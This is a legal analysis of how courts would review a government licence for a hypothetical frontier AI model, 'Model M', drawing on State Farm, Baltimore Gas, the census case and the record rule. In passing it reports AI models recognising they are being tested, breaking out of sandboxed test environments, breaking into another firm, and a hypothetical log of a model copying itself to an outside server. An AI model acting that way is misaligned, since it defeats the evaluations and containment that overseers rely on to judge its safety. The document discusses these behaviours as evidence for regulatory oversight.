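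Supporters would say that officials work more carefully when they know an outsider may challenge their decisions. That is plausible but hard to measure.

Lawsuits can be slow, which is another common objection to them. Nearly four years passed between the licence for the waste store in Texas and the Supreme Court's ruling, and a frontier model could be obsolete much sooner. But suing does not suspend a licence, so the developer can keep selling Model M unless a judge orders otherwise. Delay often hurts the challenger, because winning after two years protects nobody from a model that its developer retired after one. The developer's main loss is certainty, since customers may hesitate to build a business on a model that a court could remove. Congress could help both sides by setting short deadlines. July's FRONTIER Act included one, requiring the district court to set a schedule within 10 days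 of a suit over an emergency order.

The worry about rivals is more serious, since the broad clause helps them most. A developer with a large legal budget could challenge every licence its competitors received, hoping to unsettle their customers or extract a settlement. The usual defence of such suits, from *Sanders Brothers*, is that a rival can win only by showing that the agency made a legal error, so the public may benefit whatever the rival's motives. Burger made a similar point in the WLBT case, writing that fears of outsiders swamping agencies are "rarely borne out" because taking part costs money.

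But cost deters a church far more than it deters an AI company. Deleting "whatever the kind of harm" from the broad clause would be simpler. A rival whose own servers Model M could attack could still sue. A rival that had only lost customers would have to show that the statute was meant to protect fair competition.

Opponents also doubt, with some reason, that judges understand the evidence. The judges in the methyl bromide case changed their minds within five months about how to express a simple cancer risk, and the tests of a frontier model would be much harder to follow. But under a statute that lets developers appeal refusals, the same judges would already have to review the same kind of evidence. It is hard to see why judges competent to find Commerce too strict would not be competent to find it too lenient. Letting only developers sue could also bias the department toward approval,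 because officials could stay out of court by approving every application.

The best answer to this is that a refusal stops a company from doing something, and courts have long protected people from government coercion, while an approval coerces nobody. That is a good reason to give developers a more certain route to court than everyone else, but a much weaker reason to give no route at all to a dentist whose patient records Model M can steal.

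## Baltimore Gas v. NRDC: what a court would require the agency to have considered

If the dentist gets into court, she still has to show that the Commerce Department acted unlawfully when it licensed Model M. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court would judge the department's reasoning, not the model's safety. The department could therefore lose over a harmless model if it reasoned badly, or win over one that later turns out to be dangerous.

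In June 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test in two cases. It upheld a nuclear regulator's optimistic assumption about buried waste, and eighteen days later it rejected the repeal of a car-safety rule. Both agencies faced uncertainty, but only the nuclear regulator had dealt with it properly.

### No leaks from buried waste

To avoid arguing about long-term waste disposal every time it licensed a power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put standard figures for the effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel in a table that its licensing boards had to use. The NRC assumed in the table that long-lived waste buried deep underground would never escape. The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the table, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that it was unlawful because it stopped the boards from weighing the uncertainty of that assumption when deciding whether to license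 a particular plant.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), all eight participating justices sided with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, found that the commission had acknowledged the risks, without finding that the nuclear waste would stay put. Water might get into the salt bed where the commission expected to bury the waste, because of a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. The commission had described the evidence for a suitable site as only "tentative but favorable", and had explained why these doubts should not affect the licence for any one plant.

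O'Connor also looked at how the commission was using the assumption. It was one line in a table that exaggerated other effects, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The commission was not using it to choose a disposal site or method, which it was studying separately. Finally, the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

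More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants, which is why a company wanted to store it in west Texas. The Court had decided only that the commission's prediction was reasonable at the time, so the lack of a repository does not make the ruling wrong.

Commerce's lawyers would quote the "frontiers of science" sentence in defence of Model M's licence. Elliott (2021) argues that it was a casual remark that lower courts have turned into a doctrine. The dentist could add that O'Connor supported the sentence with a passage from a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. That passage allowed an agency to make cautious assumptions and risk "overprotection", whereas Commerce would risk protecting the public too little if it licensed a model despite serious doubts.

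*Baltimore Gas* may also help Commerce less than it helped the NRC because the statutes differ. NEPA, the environmental law that governed the waste table, does not require an agency to avoid the harms it discloses. An AI licensing statute might require Commerce to find that a model poses no unreasonable risk, and Commerce could not make that finding just by disclosing its doubts. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court said that if scientific uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgement about greenhouse gases, the EPA had to say so. If Commerce had to say the same about Model M's risks, it could not lawfully grant the licence under such a statute.

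### Seat belts that drivers could unhook

In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install either airbags or self-fastening belts for the front seats. Its road-safety agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers then chose the belts for about 99% of new cars, and drivers would be able to detach most of those belts permanently. In 1981, before the rule took effect, the agency repealed it, saying it could no longer predict enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

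State Farm and other insurers sued. Like the dentist, they were outsiders who thought the government had been too lenient with another industry, and they won. In the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White wrote that an agency's decision would normally be arbitrary and capricious if:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
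- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it
- its explanation is too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

The repeal failed mainly on the second ground. If drivers were going to unhook the belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still believed were effective. White observed that "not one sentence" of the agency's explanation discussed that option. In court, the carmakers suggested reasons for rejecting airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them.

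The justices were unanimous about the airbags but split five to four over the automatic belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used their belts more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. The agency objected that these drivers were not typical and that their cars would not start unless the belt was fastened. Justice White accepted that the agency could decide whether the results would hold for other drivers.

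However, the agency had ignored drivers' inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. White wrote that an agency can act on uncertain evidence, but it cannot justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and three other justices, thought the agency's explanation of its doubts about belts was adequate, though "by no means a model".

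Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, reconciles the two decisions by arguing that courts closely examine how an agency reached and explained its conclusion, but let it decide which scientific arguments to believe and how to interpret incomplete data. Other scholars think *Baltimore Gas* is more typical of how the Supreme Court treats agencies. Adler accepts that they may be right, but doubts that the same is true of the appeals courts, which hear most challenges. A suit over Model M would probably end in one of those courts.

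### Four later decisions

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) arose after the Federal Communications Commission relaxed limits on how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company could own in the same area. An appeals court objected that the commission had poor data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kavanaugh acknowledged that the data were far from perfect, but wrote that the commission had asked the public for better data and had made a reasonable prediction from what it received. He added that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies.

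*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) is more useful to challengers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a single plan to stop pollution in 23 states from drifting into others. During the public comment period, critics warned that its calculations might no longer be valid if some states dropped out. Courts then blocked the agency from applying the plan in 12 of them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to this objection. In dissent, Justice Barrett doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly or that the answer would have changed the plan.

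The dentist could use *Ohio* most easily if the licensing statute required Commerce to invite comments, because a confidential review might produce no outside objections to answer. The APA requires an agency to give brief reasons when it denies an application, but not when it approves one. Commerce would still be unwise to license Model M without giving reasons. White wrote in *State Farm* that a court will uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably discern "the agency's path", and a judge might not be able to discern it from the licence alone.

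*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts that Justice Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion in 1984, admitted during the justices' deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge must now interpret the statute herself, even if it is confusing.

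The judge would therefore decide, for example, whether "unreasonable risk" covers a model that escapes its developer's control, and whether Commerce may weigh a model's economic benefits against its dangers. But Chief Justice Roberts also wrote in *Loper Bright* that Congress can leave an agency some room for judgement by using words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". Once she had settled what kinds of risk count, she would probably let Commerce decide how much risk was unreasonable, so long as it explained why.

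The most recent decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), strongly favours agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit held that the board should have studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–0. The board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time and place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, used one word, "Deference", to sum up judicial review under NEPA.

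In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended deference to agencies on what a statute means. In *Seven County* (2025), it insisted on deference about how much study is enough, which courts had long left largely to agencies. That difference in subject may explain the two rulings. Caputo suggests a less ordinary explanation, that the justices want government to be easier to understand and are happy to defer when this makes the process simpler.

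### Is a deliberate attack too speculative to discuss?

Many of the worst possible outcomes with Model M depend on someone choosing to do harm. Commerce might argue that it need not discuss such misuse because it cannot predict what criminals will do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two appeals courts disagreed about a similar argument.

The NRC had licensed a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Local campaigners wanted it to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there, which they thought NEPA required. The commission refused, arguing that an attack was too remote from its decision, that nobody could measure the risk, that NEPA did not require agencies to analyse the worst case, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters.

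In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that none of these reasons justified a blanket refusal. The court found it hard to see how an attack could be too speculative to study when the commission was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of the same threat. It also held that the commission did not need a numerical probability to consider how attackers might strike, what they could damage and how much radiation might escape. Secrecy might be a reason to withhold parts of the analysis from the public, but not to skip it.

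In 2009 New Jersey made a similar argument against a new licence for its Oyster Creek reactor, and lost. The Third Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, held that the licence did not have a "reasonably close causal relationship" with the effects of an attack. It noted that the NRC had no control over the airspace above the reactor. The NRC had also already considered such an attack, and the judges accepted that the effects would be no worse than those of a severe accident, as Courthouse News reported. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the ruling on causation "troubling" because the court had not considered NEPA's purpose.

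Agencies have found the Ninth Circuit's rule fairly easy to satisfy. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon, and the campaigners challenged that too. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011) and also refused to make the commission share sensitive security information with them in a closed hearing.

In a similar case, the Navy discussed a possible attack on a site it owned in downtown San Diego and concluded that the risk was too speculative and remote to need further analysis, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Ninth Circuit upheld that conclusion in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016). So an agency may decide that an attack is unlikely, provided it has considered the particular site.

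The dentist's argument would be stronger than the one over Diablo Canyon. Misuse would be one of the main reasons for licensing AI models, whereas terrorism is a peripheral concern of an environmental law. Commerce can also withhold Model M itself, but the NRC could not keep aircraft away from a reactor. The government could hardly call misuse too speculative after developing its classified hacking test and restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026.

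But she should not rely on *Mothers for Peace* alone. It binds only courts in the western states, and the campaigners won under NEPA after losing their claims under the nuclear licensing law and the APA. The decision also drew on White House regulations that the government has since rescinded.

The case is less helpful for the most extreme risks. The Ninth Circuit distinguished its own 1988 ruling that the Air Force, when it built an emergency communications network, did not have to consider nuclear war because the link between the two was too remote. Commerce could argue that human extinction is comparable to nuclear war. The success of that argument might depend on whether the developer's own tests had shown that Model M had the relevant abilities.

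### What Commerce would have to discuss

Suppose the statute lets Commerce license a model's release only if it finds that the model "poses no unreasonable risk to public safety", and lets it attach conditions to the licence. A court would probably treat the main issues as follows.

| Matter | Must Commerce discuss it? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| The statute's own criteria | Yes, all of them | *Loper Bright* and *State Farm* |
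| Reliance on the developer's tests | Yes, but it may rely on them | *Prometheus* and *State Farm* |
| Signs that the model recognises tests | Yes, if it knew of them | *State Farm* |
| Misuse | Yes | *State Farm*, supported by *Mothers for Peace* |
| Use inside the company before release | Yes, as evidence of how the model behaves; as a risk in itself, only if the licence covers it | *State Farm* |
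| Later fine-tuning (further training) by customers | Yes, if the licence allows it | *State Farm* |
| Release of the model's weights | Yes, if the licence allows it; otherwise probably not | *State Farm*; by analogy, *Seven County* |
| Staged release | Yes, at least briefly | *State Farm* |
| Known contrary evidence | Yes | *State Farm*, and *Ohio* for formal objections |

Commerce can err by considering factors outside the criteria Congress set, as well as by ignoring one of those criteria. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases partly on the ground that regulation might make it harder for the President to negotiate on climate. The Court held that this reason was unrelated to the question Congress had set, which was whether the gases endangered people. A court could fault Commerce for the same error if it approved Model M to keep the United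 States ahead of China, unless Congress had made competitiveness one of the criteria.

#### The developer's tests

After *Prometheus*, the dentist is unlikely to win by arguing that Commerce should have run all the tests itself. A judge also could not order Commerce to hire outside testers just because she thought they would improve the review. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier round of the dispute over nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot impose procedures that no statute requires.

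But Commerce has to assess the tests it receives. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the commission relied on an environmental statement from the New York power authority that wanted to build a transmission line. The federal appeals court in New York held that the commission had given up part of its job, since an applicant's statement may rest on "self-serving assumptions". In 2023 Congress amended NEPA so that applicants can draft these documents, but the agency must still evaluate them independently and take responsibility for their contents. A court would probably expect something similar from Commerce, which could repeat a sample of the developer's tests or have its own experts check the methods.

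A model that recognises tests makes this harder, because it may behave better in them than in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of how it behaves).

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

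If Commerce had both kinds of result for Model M and mentioned only the reassuring ones, its decision would be highly vulnerable to challenge. The Fifth Circuit's criticism of the FDA over unreported mifepristone complications would also apply, because Commerce would be treating a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety when it had reason to think it would not hear about problems.

Commerce could still decide that the tests were good enough. Whether a model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests is much like the question of whether surveys of unusual drivers applied to all drivers. White left that question to the agency, and objected only when the agency ignored a factor that its own studies had identified as important.

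#### Before and after release

If the statute covered only release, Commerce would not have to separately assess the dangers of the developer's own use of Model M. If it refused a licence because of those dangers, it might be relying on a factor Congress had not intended it to consider. But the model's behaviour inside the company can be evidence of how it would behave after release. If Model M had broken into another firm during testing, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Commerce would have to explain why customers' copies would not do the same.

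Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. If the licence lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, Commerce would need to consider whether the developer could detect and stop dangerous changes. Releasing the weights is a bigger step because anyone can then copy them, and neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies. A licence that allowed release without discussing it would probably fail judicial review.

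If the developer needed another licence to release the weights, Commerce could reasonably wait to consider the risks of release until the developer applied for one. It would cite *Seven County* for the idea that an agency can deal with one project at a time, though that decision offers only limited support because it interpreted NEPA, not a safety law. This argument for waiting doesn't cover theft, because no licence application would come before it. Commerce should probably discuss how well the developer protects the weights, for the same reasons that it should discuss misuse.

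*Baltimore Gas* offers a way to avoid repeating this work. O'Connor allowed the NRC to assess nuclear waste once for all plants, because every plant adds similar waste to the same repository. Commerce could likewise make a general finding about how hard it is to steal weights from data centres that meet a certain standard. A general finding about a model's hacking ability would be harder to make, because that ability differs from one model to the next.

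#### Other options and other opinions

White did not require agencies to discuss every alternative "conceivable by the mind of man", but the agency had to discuss airbags because they were already an option under the rule it was repealing. Staged release is similarly familiar from the launch of GPT-5.6. If the statute allowed Commerce to require it, a judge would expect at least a few sentences on why Commerce had not. The judge would expect more if Commerce had required a staged release for an equally capable model the year before, because an agency has to explain a change of course.

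An agency can grant an approval despite contrary evidence. In *Prometheus*, two studies seemed to show that an earlier loosening of the FCC's rules had reduced minority ownership. The FCC discussed them and interpreted them differently, which was enough. Two NRC commissioners had criticised the assumption about buried waste but still accepted it for this limited purpose, so O'Connor used their separate opinions to support the commission. But according to Adler, a court can reverse an agency for ignoring relevant scientific evidence. The dentist should therefore look for warnings that Commerce received and did not answer, although the rules on which documents a court may see could make them hard to find.

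### Two approval statements

Suppose Commerce issues this statement when it licenses Model M:

> The developer ran 4,000 safety tests, and Model M passed all of them. The Department has reviewed the results and is confident in them. Every frontier model involves substantial uncertainty. Nobody can quantify the risk that criminals will misuse Model M, and in our expert judgement that risk is speculative. Releasing it promptly will help the United States keep its lead in AI. We find that Model M poses no unreasonable risk to public safety and approve its release.

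Commerce's approval would probably fail this review. Commerce relies on America's lead in AI, a factor the statute does not mention. It dismisses misuse because it cannot quantify the risk, reasoning the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Mothers for Peace*. It mentions "substantial uncertainty" without saying what is uncertain, and it does not discuss staged release. If its files also contain a report that Model M often recognised when it was being tested, Commerce's confidence in the test results runs counter to that evidence, or at least ignores it.

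Now suppose it issues this one instead:

> We may license Model M only if it poses no unreasonable risk to public safety. The developer ran most of the tests. Our staff repeated a tenth of them and got similar results. Model M broke into 6 of 50 test networks, and the best model on sale broke into 5. We expect criminals to try to use Model M for this. In 70% of the tests of its behaviour, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so we gave its good conduct little weight. We rely instead on the small difference in ability and on the conditions of this licence. The developer must check customers' identities, monitor their use for attacks and block attackers within an hour. It may not release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. An outside tester got past the safeguards in two days and advised us to refuse the licence. The developer has fixed that flaw, but we expect people to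 find others. We do not think this justifies refusal, because attackers who succeed will gain little that they cannot get elsewhere. For the same reason, we decided against limiting release to security firms for the first two months. Those firms told us that existing models find almost all the flaws that Model M finds. We cannot estimate the chance of a serious attack. We find that the added risk is small and, under these conditions, not unreasonable.

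This would probably survive review, although it discloses far more problems. Commerce admits that its evidence is weak in places, says what it relied on instead, and addresses the option and the opinion that count against its decision. A judge could follow its reasoning from the test results to the finding. She might think an hour is far too long to let an attacker keep working, but that would not be a reason to cancel the licence.

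Both statements could be about the same model. The first could even be about a safer one.

The dentist would therefore do better to look for a gap between the second statement and the department's own files than to argue that 6 networks out of 50 is too many. The files might show that the older model broke into 5 networks only after its testers had spent ten times as long on each, so that the two figures are not comparable, or that the security firms had actually asked for the two months. The first discovery would undermine Commerce's reason for calling the added risk small, and the second its reason for rejecting a staged release. Opponents of the weedkiller dicamba got its approval overturned in 2020 partly by showing that the EPA had understated risks documented in its own evidence.

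If she won, Commerce might license Model M again with a better explanation, but agencies sometimes reach a different result when they have to reconsider. In 1984, a year after *State Farm*, the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to start installing airbags or automatic belts, unless enough states passed laws requiring people to wear ordinary seat belts.

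## The census citizenship case: which evidence the court may see

The dentist needs Commerce's files to find a gap between them and its approval statement. The record rule limits the court to the evidence Commerce had and the reasons it gave when it decided, so she can rely on what was in the files but usually cannot add outside evidence, even if it is better.

### Three cases behind the rule

The part of the rule about reasons comes from a dispute over shares. The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus 4% interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had set for people in positions of trust.

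In the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter found that the court decisions the SEC had relied on did not support its order. The SEC's lawyers offered a better reason, based on the commission's own experience of reorganisations, but the commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Frankfurter would not uphold the order for that reason, because Congress had left the judgement to the SEC and the SEC had not made it. The commission then reissued the order for the better reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

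The rule on which evidence a court may see comes from a lawsuit that residents and conservation groups brought over a plan to run a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would have destroyed 26 acres of the park and separated the zoo from the rest of it. Federal law barred the Transportation Secretary from funding a road through a park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he had approved this one without explaining why there was no such alternative. The government defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and two lower courts accepted them.

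In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court called the affidavits after-the-fact rationalisations. It told the trial judge to use the full record that had been before the Secretary when he decided.

A case about a bank application is closer to Model M's licence, because the agency ruled without a hearing or formal findings. In 1967 a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency sent an examiner, heard from interested parties and refused in a brief letter. After a second investigation he refused again, writing that he could not "reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listing the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. An appeals court found this explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which both sides could present new evidence.

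In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court cancelled that trial. No statute required the Comptroller to hold a hearing, so the judge had to work from "the administrative record already in existence". If the agency's explanation was inadequate, the judge could ask it to explain further in an affidavit or testimony. But the Comptroller had said that Hartsville did not need another bank, and the court had to judge his refusal on that reason. If the record did not support it, the court had to cancel the refusal and return the application to him.

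Courts now usually send a decision back to the agency even when the only problem is an explanation they cannot follow. The dentist therefore will not get a trial at which her experts and the developer's argue about how dangerous Model M is. A judge who finds the file inadequate also cannot direct the department's research. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that an appeals court had exceeded its authority by ordering an investigation into a claimed shortage of natural gas.

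### The Voting Rights Act explanation

A court that relies on an agency's file has to assume that the file is complete and that the stated reason is genuine. When the government planned to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, the agency's file was incomplete and its stated reason was not genuine.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question in December 2017 to get more detailed data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act's protections for minority voters. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, had recommended using existing government records instead, because it expected the question to discourage noncitizens from responding. Eighteen states, several cities and counties, and groups that work with immigrants sued.

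In June the government gave the court its record, including the Justice Department's letter. Soon afterwards Ross added a memo in which he said he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would request it. The plaintiffs argued that earlier documents must therefore be missing. The judge ordered the government to complete the record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The judge also let the plaintiffs question officials under oath, though the Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross himself.

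This evidence showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration courts office, neither of which enforces the Act. Ross himself eventually contacted the attorney general. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that followed. The Justice Department then declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways of getting the data.

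In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and four conservative justices that the evidence supported adding the question, because Ross could reasonably decide that more complete data was worth the risk of fewer responses. But Roberts also held, with the four liberal justices, that the decision could not stand because Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

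Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with a policy in mind, seek other agencies' support and have political motives they do not mention. But Ross had said he was adding the question in response to a routine request, when his own department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

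The Court sent the decision back, so Ross could in principle have tried again and given his real reason. But the government had said it needed to finalise the census forms for printing by the end of June. On 2 July the Justice Department announced that the forms would not include the citizenship question, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He predicted that opponents of any important policy would allege a hidden motive and demand documents.

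The ruling is also less useful to future challengers than it looks. The government agreed to add its internal papers, so the Court did not have to decide whether they belonged in the record. The government had also conceded that a false reason would justify sending the decision back to the agency. *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) argues that this concession left the Court little choice. Commerce's lawyers would probably concede neither point in a case about Model M.

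Suppose Commerce said that it licensed Model M because the tests showed little added risk. A court would not overturn the licence just because emails showed that the Secretary had always wanted to approve the model. The dentist would have a much better case if the emails showed that the Secretary had promised the licence before testing began, and that his staff had then asked the developer to write a safety finding for him to sign.

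### Completing the record and going outside it

A challenger who asks a judge to complete the record claims that the agency left out something it had when it decided. Courts presume that an agency has compiled its record properly, so she needs specific evidence that something is missing, such as a document that refers to the missing one. Ross's memo was evidence of this kind.

Going outside the record means using material the agency did not have, or questioning officials about their thinking. Courts allow it only in a few situations:

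- There is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", as *Overton Park* put it.
- The agency gave so little explanation that the judge cannot otherwise review the decision.
- The judge needs background to understand a technical subject.
- In some courts, the judge needs to check whether the agency overlooked a relevant factor.

An expert could therefore explain to the judge how people get past a model's safeguards, but could not testify that Model M's safeguards are too weak. The bad-faith exception is hard to use because the first signs of bad faith usually have to come from the record itself. In the census case, Roberts held that the trial judge had allowed officials to be questioned too early, and that only the 12,000 extra pages justified the questioning.

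### What goes into Model M's record

The record would certainly include the developer's application and the test report that Commerce relied on. The developer would call much of this material a trade secret, but a judge can limit access to the dentist's lawyers and experts.

It is harder to decide whether the court may see the raw test logs. Suppose the developer sent Commerce a 400-page report and a hard drive with the full logs of 4,000 tests, and the staff read the report but never opened the drive. The log of test 3,112 shows Model M copying itself to an outside server, but according to the report, the model never left the test environment.

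In 1989 the Ninth Circuit defined the record as everything "directly or indirectly considered by agency decision-makers", including evidence against the agency's position. The dentist would say that Commerce considered the logs indirectly, because it relied on a report that summarised them. The government would answer that Commerce could not have considered logs that nobody opened. A broad reading of "indirectly" could cover every document in an agency's possession, and some judges have required proof that the material, or someone's account of it, reached the decision-makers.

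The dentist has the better argument, which is that the hard drive belongs in the record. The developer submitted it in support of the application, and the report is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. If unopened evidence did not count, an agency could protect a weak decision by choosing not to open evidence that might undermine it. With the log in the record, Commerce's finding that the model stayed contained would run counter to the evidence before the agency.

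If the logs had stayed on the developer's servers, they would not be in the record, however damning they were. The dentist could argue only that Commerce should have asked for them, and that argument is difficult to make after *Prometheus*. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to submit their logs and Commerce to examine a sample.

She may be unable to obtain staff dissents, even if the Secretary read them. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that internal documents in which officials debate a decision are not part of the record, because a court judges the reasons the agency gave rather than the discussion behind them. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2024. Both courts leave an exception for bad faith or other misconduct. A tester's memo urging the Secretary to refuse the licence would therefore probably be excluded from the record, but the tester's results should be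 included.

This makes it easier for an agency to overrule its experts quietly. The FDA's rules limit the problem by requiring its decision files to show significant disagreements among staff and how the agency resolved them. An AI statute could require the same and state that those documents belong in the record.

The court may consider an outside auditor's report if Commerce had it before deciding. Commerce might never receive the report if the developer hired the auditor, as six companies agreed in December to do. A warning that reached only the developer would not help the dentist show that Commerce reasoned badly. But it might be grounds for revoking the licence if the developer had been required to disclose it.

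### Classified annexes

Commerce might put its most important findings, such as how Model M could help someone attack a power station, in a classified annex. Even a company that an order directly harms has no right to see classified material. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near restricted Navy airspace in Oregon. A government committee that reviews foreign investment found that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, but neither he nor the committee explained what the threat was.

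The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but not to see the classified evidence. The committee later handed over 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. According to Mondaq's copy of the article, the case had not changed the order to sell.

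*Ralls* would help Model M's developer if Commerce revoked its licence, but it does little for the dentist, who has no property right in the licence. Her claim to the unclassified record comes from the APA, which requires the court to review the "whole record" or the parts the parties cite.

A judge can read the classified part without showing it to the challenger. The D.C. Circuit did this in 2004, when two Saudi pilots challenged a decision that had revoked their American flying certificates for security reasons. It upheld the decision partly on evidence that the pilots and their lawyers never saw. The dentist would face the same disadvantage. If a test in the annex was badly designed, for example, no one would be there to point it out to the judge.

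Judges can be reluctant to rely on secret evidence when they have an alternative. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government filed classified evidence, and TikTok objected that it could not respond to evidence it had not seen. The court upheld the law on the public record alone. The Supreme Court did the same in January 2025, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased it had not considered the classified evidence.

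That option may not exist for Model M. TikTok was challenging an Act of Congress, so the court did not have to review an agency's file. If Commerce's real reasons for the licence were in the annex, a judge could not assess them without reading it. The department could make the public part of the case much fairer by publishing an unclassified summary of its main reasons.

### New evidence of injury

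The record rule does not apply to standing, because an agency has no reason to collect evidence about who might later sue it. To prove standing, the dentist can file bills, affidavits and test results that did not exist when Commerce granted the licence.

The courts in the census case used two versions of the same forecast. When Ross decided to add the citizenship question, the Census Bureau expected it to cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, and the Supreme Court judged his reasoning on that figure. Months later the Bureau raised its estimate to 5.8%, and the trial judge used the new figure to decide whether the states had standing. The Supreme Court accepted this, noting that some states would lose federal money if the census undercounted those households by as little as 2%.

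Suppose the dentist hires a security firm after Commerce issues the licence, and the firm uses Model M to break into her server. She can use the result to show that the model threatens her, but not to show that Commerce was wrong to call the risk small. Her lawyers should file it with her evidence of standing and search the department's files for a similar result that it already had.

### A dangerous capability discovered a month later

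Suppose that a month after the approval, university researchers discover that Model M can take control of the pumps at water treatment plants, which none of the earlier tests covered. A court cannot overturn the original licence because of this discovery, since Commerce did not act arbitrarily by failing to consider something nobody had told it.

The discovery may still help indirectly. Once the dentist's lawyers know what to look for, they may find early signs of the ability in the old logs, which they can use as evidence. Commerce could also ask the court to send the licence back so that Commerce could consider the discovery, and courts often grant such requests.

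If Commerce does nothing, the dentist can petition it to revoke the licence. The petition would start a new decision with its own record, so she should attach the researchers' findings and everything else she might need in court. If Commerce refused, a judge could review whether it had responded rationally to evidence that was useless in the first lawsuit.

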